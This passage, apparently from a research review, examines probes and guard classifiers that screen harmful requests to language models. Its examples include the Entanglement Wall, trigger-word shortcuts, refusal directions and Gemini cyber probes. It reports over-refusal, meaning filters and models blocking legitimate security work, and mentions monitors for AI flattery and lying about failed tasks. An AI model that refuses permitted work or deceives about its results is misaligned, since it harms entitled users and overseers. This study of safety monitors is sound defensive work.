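| Compared with the safe average | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unlabelled pool | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Pool with 5% unsafe responses | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
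| Small labelled unsafe set | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

The full pools recovered much of the improvement, but the pools with 5% unsafe responses recovered little. The distance between the average of the known safe responses and the average of the pool's safe responses was 0.6 to 1.4 times the distance between the safe and unsafe means, while making 5% of a pool unsafe shifts its average by only 0.05 times that distance. Ordinary traffic may well be less than 5% unsafe, so collecting a few hundred unsafe examples is the safer choice.

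### Measuring the spread of safe examples

A filter can use safe examples alone if it measures how unusual a text is compared with them, instead of finding a direction in which safety increases. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text is from the average safe text, relative to how much safe texts vary in that direction. A shift of 0.2 counts as 2 in a direction where safe texts have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.4 where the standard deviation is 0.5.

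In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added this distance, measured on hidden states, to a trained safety classifier. They tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour missing from the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed tasks. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 44.8%.

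But unusual texts are often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined filter flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the safe examples lowered the combined filter's rate to 7.6%. This fix needs few examples, but developers can apply it only to kinds of harmless text that they have thought of or that the filter has already blocked by mistake.

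## Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject

A company that runs its own language model can screen requests without a separate encoder, using a probe on the hidden states the model already computes. This adds almost no computation. The hard cases are requests on a dangerous subject. A security analyst who needs to remove malware from a hospital's network may ask how it spreads, while someone else may ask because they want to make it spread faster. A filter that detects only the subject can't distinguish between these users.

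### Good ranking without a usable threshold

A probe can score the harmful request above the legitimate one on every subject and still fail as a filter. Suppose the harmful requests on two subjects score 5 and 9, and the legitimate requests on those subjects score 4 and 8. No single threshold classifies all four correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also blocks the legitimate one at 8.

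Scores follow this pattern when they mostly measure the subject. Here the subject contributes 4.5 in one pair and 8.5 in the other, while the requested action adds or subtracts only 0.5. Comparing the two requests in a pair cancels the subject's contribution, but in practice a request comes with no matching request to compare it with.

In the example, every pair is in the right order. The AUROC is 0.75 because it also compares requests from different pairs, and three of the four comparisons are right. The balanced error, which averages the share of harmful requests missed and the share of legitimate ones blocked, is 0.25 at the best threshold. Guessing would give 0.5.

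### The Entanglement Wall

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) looked for this pattern in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz scored requests by taking a dot product with a difference-of-means direction. This direction was computed from 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of openly harmful instructions, and 100 in Alpaca, a collection of everyday ones. Schwarz used another 100 requests from each to choose the layer and set a threshold that about 95% of the harmful requests exceeded, then kept the direction and threshold fixed.

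The main test used 70 matched pairs of requests. In each pair, one request asked for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work, such as analysis, content moderation or authorised defence. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz checked that both requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form.

For comparison, Schwarz also scored 320 more AdvBench requests and 250 prompts from XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that look risky, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The broad AUROC in the table compares AdvBench with XSTest.

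| Model | Broad AUROC | AUROC on matched pairs | Harmful requests detected (of 70) | Legitimate partners blocked (of 70) | XSTest prompts blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

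The probes ranked 83% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but at the fixed thresholds they blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. A new threshold only partly solved the problem. When Schwarz set it on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the balanced error was still 0.23 to 0.33, close to the 0.25 in the example above. In three more sets, totaling 380 pairs, the original thresholds blocked 47% to 100% of the legitimate requests.

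Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only for probes that meet conditions fixed in advance. These include a drop in AUROC of more than 0.10 and a balanced error above 0.20, both with statistical confidence. The probes for Llama and the two Mistral models met every condition, but the evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed.

### Why XSTest missed the problem

In prompts like the one about Python, the risky word has a different sense. A model's hidden states separate senses by context, as they do for "bank", so a direction that detects dangerous subjects can give such a prompt a low score. The legitimate requests in the matched pairs, by contrast, are about dangerous subjects, and in all five models the middle 80% of their scores lay entirely above the middle 80% of the XSTest scores.

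Length may have contributed to this shift. The requests in the 70 pairs are 20 to 38 words long, longer than a typical XSTest prompt. Schwarz formed each request's vector by taking the largest value in each dimension across its tokens, and extra tokens can change those values. But both requests in a pair fall within that range, so length is unlikely to explain why their scores overlap.

A detector can also do badly on both tests. Schwarz tried another detector that compares the hidden states of the model's reply with stored examples as the model writes. On the three smaller models, it blocked 63% to 70% of the XSTest prompts and 46% to 74% of the legitimate requests in the 70 pairs. A developer needs to test on both kinds of harmless example because the result on one doesn't predict the result on the other.

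### Fewer false blocks, more misses

The difference of means is a simple method, so Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same 200 requests: logistic regression, a small neural network, and a method that can draw curved boundaries. With thresholds set by the same rule, they blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the pairs, and usually far fewer. But they detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones, compared with at least 92% of the AdvBench requests held back for testing.

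Logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B gave the best balance, blocking 5 of the 70 legitimate requests and detecting 47 of the 70 harmful ones, which still misses about a third. Logistic regression also raised the AUROC in every model, to between 0.80 and 0.89, so some of the improvement is not just from a change of threshold.

### What better training data can recover

The hidden states contain much of the missing distinction. For the three smaller models, Schwarz trained classifiers on four-fifths of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest. Their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995, and their balanced error was 0.04 to 0.11. They also reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs, so they had learned more than the particular requests in the original 70.

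Simple text features also did well with this training. A classifier that counts words and two-word phrases had an AUROC of 0.955, and one that uses the embeddings of a small text encoder had 0.908. Many of the pairs can evidently be told apart by their wording, perhaps because legitimate requests more often contain words such as "review" or "classify". High accuracy after matched training therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found the model's own judgement of harm.

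The hidden states contain information that carries over to the matched pairs better than vocabulary does. When Schwarz trained the word-counting classifier on AdvBench and Alpaca instead, its AUROC fell from 0.976 on the broad test to 0.535 on the matched pairs, close to chance. The probes on hidden states fell to between 0.70 and 0.86.

A developer may not need matched pairs to get much of the improvement. Schwarz also fitted probes to a larger collection with 24 categories of harmful requests and 19 of harmless ones. The better of two methods corrects the difference of means for how the dimensions vary together, so that one dimension can cancel noise in another. In the three smaller models, it ranked the harmful request above the legitimate one in all 70 pairs and had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. It flagged 66 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and 11 to 18 of the 70 legitimate ones when its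 thresholds were set on the larger collection.

The method still blocked 16% to 26% of legitimate requests in these hard cases, though that is far better than blocking nearly all of them. The developer would have had little warning, since the same thresholds blocked only 1 of 479 harmless requests in the larger collection. On the other three sets of pairs, the method detected 81% to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of legitimate ones. Schwarz chose to test the thresholds after seeing how well the method ranked the pairs, which may make the results look better than they should. The training data, prompt formatting and way of combining tokens also changed together, so we can't tell which helped most.

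The study has other limits. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz alone reviewed them. In a later check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94% of the labels but judged that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of its comparisons. Removing pairs with disputed labels changed the AUROC by at most 0.023. All the requests are short and in English, and the models are small by current standards. The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were versions that other people had modified to refuse less. The pairs are deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often a filter would block real users.

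### Trigger words and familiar phrasing

Probes trained on broad data can succeed by learning superficial cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's hidden state to distinguish a collection of harmful requests from a collection of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same two collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy.

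To find out what the probes had learned, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of the requests with harmless ones but keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the edited requests as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased edited requests from two of the collections without changing their harmless meaning, and the probes flagged only 0% to 17% of them.

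Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to the phrasing typical of harmful collections. The drop after rephrasing supports this, but some of it may have come from the removal of odd wording. The team had told GPT-4o to choose replacements that resemble the original words. This can produce unnatural sentences, like the one about bread, which rephrasing would tend to repair.

The probes also relied on trigger words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, whereas Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different training data, layers, tokens and thresholds, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. One probe's good XSTest result is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform, even when both use hidden states.

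The models themselves could do better than the probes. When the team asked three of them whether a request was harmful, they answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmful and two harmless collections. Those collections contrast openly harmful requests with everyday ones, so the models may not do as well on matched pairs. Still, the result shows that a probe can fail on requests that the model can classify when asked.

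### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which stops a classifier from benefiting from a collection's familiar style. The results given earlier were for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Across four models, leaving out each dataset in turn lowered the AUROC from at least 0.996 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

The averages don't show how much detection varied between collections. The Llama probe detected 91% of the requests in AdvBench when that collection was left out of training, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, when HarmBench was left out.

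One possible remedy is to remove the directions that identify a prompt's dataset. Fomin removed the 16 that did this best, and average accuracy on the left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect harm. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

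Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard detected 97% of the direct harmful requests and blocked 3% of the harmless prompts. The Llama probe detected 70% and blocked 7%, though it did better on most other kinds of attack. The comparison may favour Llama Guard, because Fomin could leave a dataset out of the probe's training but not out of Llama Guard's.

A probe still needs to be tested on matched pairs, even if it has been tested on datasets left out of its training. Fomin's harmless datasets consist mainly of ordinary questions, instructions and company emails. A probe that only detects dangerous subjects could pass a test on new datasets of that kind and still block the security analyst's legitimate request.

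### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Chatbots also refuse some harmless requests when no filter is in place. This is called over-refusal, and XSTest was originally designed to measure it. A filter that predicts harm from the direction that makes a model refuse could repeat the model's unnecessary refusals.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They examined the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also contains formatting markers after the request. Both hidden states can contain information from the entire request.

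The team compared harmful and harmless requests, including harmful ones the model answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. A harmless request that the model refuses can therefore group with harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second.

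To test whether the two directions have different effects, the team added a question about whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". It tended to answer "Certainly" when the team shifted its hidden states along the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they used the refusal direction.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger a refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless request and a word a model might use to refuse. The refusal direction could have made "No" more likely even if it also changed the model's judgement.

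Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a filter called Latent Guard, which compares a request with both the average harmful request and the average harmless one. They report that it matched or outperformed the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of disguised harmful request, and that it was particularly useful for harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

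A single harmfulness direction averaged over fraud, weapons and malware may fit each of them imperfectly. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open language model, also found that the directions for different kinds of harm were related but distinct.

Researchers studying over-refusal also need tests that keep the task the same and change the purpose. Schwarz describes one such benchmark, OpenSafeIntent, published by Uppaal and colleagues in 2026, which gives each task a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Comparing a model's responses to the three versions can show whether it becomes more cautious because of the user's stated purpose or because of the subject.

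### Using every layer

Choosing one layer may discard useful information from the others. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, describe SIREN, a classifier that combines them all. It works in four steps:

1. It averages the hidden states of all tokens at each layer.
2. It trains a linear probe for each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero, and keeps the dimensions with the largest weights.
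3. It multiplies the values from each layer by a number that reflects how well that layer's probe did.
4. It passes the combined values to a small neural network, which makes the decision.

If f is the F1 score of a layer's probe, the multiplier in the third step is (f − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f). If three layers score 70, 80 and 85, their multipliers are 0, 0.67 and 1, so the weakest layer has no influence. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, SIREN trains only 14 million parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

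Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, using the same four underlying language models. Across seven collections of prompts and responses, SIREN's average F1 was 85.6 to 86.7, compared with 70.7 to 83.4 for the guard models. Qwen3Guard scored higher than SIREN on two of the seven, ToxicChat and WildGuard.

SIREN had the advantage of training on other examples from the same seven collections, and Fomin's results show how much that can help. But SIREN also beat the guard models on a collection of reasoning by language models that was new to it, by an average F1 difference of about 11 points for the largest pair, so the gain isn't only due to familiar data. An average over collections like these doesn't show how many security analysts the filter would block, though, and the layer multipliers would give more weight to a layer that detects subjects if that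 improved results on the training data.

### Probes in a working product

Google uses probes to screen requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind them. Requests for help with an attack are hard to identify because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems.

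Security experts collected legitimate requests that look like attacks, such as requests to explain a famous data breach or check code for weaknesses. Some went into the training data and others into the test. The probe the team selected for further study gives each token a learned weight, averages the weighted scores over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table gives percentage results for short prompts.

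| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Legitimate security requests flagged | Attack requests detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05 | 11.4 | 86.3 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3 | 14.1 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify | 0.2 | 6.7 | 84.0 |

The selected probe flagged 6.7% of legitimate security requests, almost ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. A developer who tested it only on ordinary traffic would have missed this. The rate is still far below those in Schwarz's main experiment, and a likely reason is that the probe's training data included legitimate security requests. But the two tests are not equivalent, because Google's legitimate requests were not matched one by one with harmful ones. Judging from the percentages, Google's test also probably included only 149 legitimate security requests, so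 6.7% would be ten requests.

The threshold depends on how the developer weighs each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false-block rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed and 2 to the false-block rate on legitimate security requests. They accept blocking some security work because attacks are rare and they want to affect almost no ordinary users.

These weights can change which classifier looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an average error of 1.5% and the selected probe 1.6% when Google's weights are applied to only the three columns of the table. With equal weights, the probe is better, with an average error of 5.3% compared with 7.7% for Flash. Flash's many errors on legitimate security requests hardly count under Google's weights, but a company whose customers are mostly security professionals would probably weight them more heavily.

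A probe can also allow requests that score below one threshold, flag those above a higher one, and send the uncertain cases in between to a slower language model. When the selected probe sent 8% of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. One such combination outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. The language model must also still classify the requests it receives from their text.

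### Permission outside the text

Better examples can teach a classifier to separate "explain how this malware spread" from "make this malware spread faster", because the texts ask for different actions. No example can teach it to separate two users who send the same text. Schwarz expresses the problem as

H = h(T, I, C)

Here H is the right decision, T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, including the user's role and whether a system's owner has given permission. A probe has access only to T, which may include what the user writes about I and C.

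In the earlier example of the locksmith and the burglar, suppose 95 locksmiths and 5 burglars send the same question. A classifier that uses only the text must treat all 100 requests the same way, so it either blocks the locksmiths or lets the burglars through. Using a larger model or a better probe doesn't remove this limitation.

Users can state their role or purpose in the request, but the hidden states then contain no evidence that the statement is true. A probe may also fail to use such information correctly. Schwarz cites a 2026 study by Sadhu and colleagues in which probes and guard models often detected general signs of a violation but failed to apply a rule they had been given to the specific case.

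An operator can get some of the missing evidence from other sources. A security company's account can carry a verified role, and a testing service can check that a customer owns a system before helping to probe it for weaknesses. Schwarz suggests combining such records with human review and limits on use. A high score alone should not override trusted evidence of permission, and the operator should still run the other checks when the score is low. Schwarz did not test a complete system of this kind, so it is unknown how many legitimate users it would spare.
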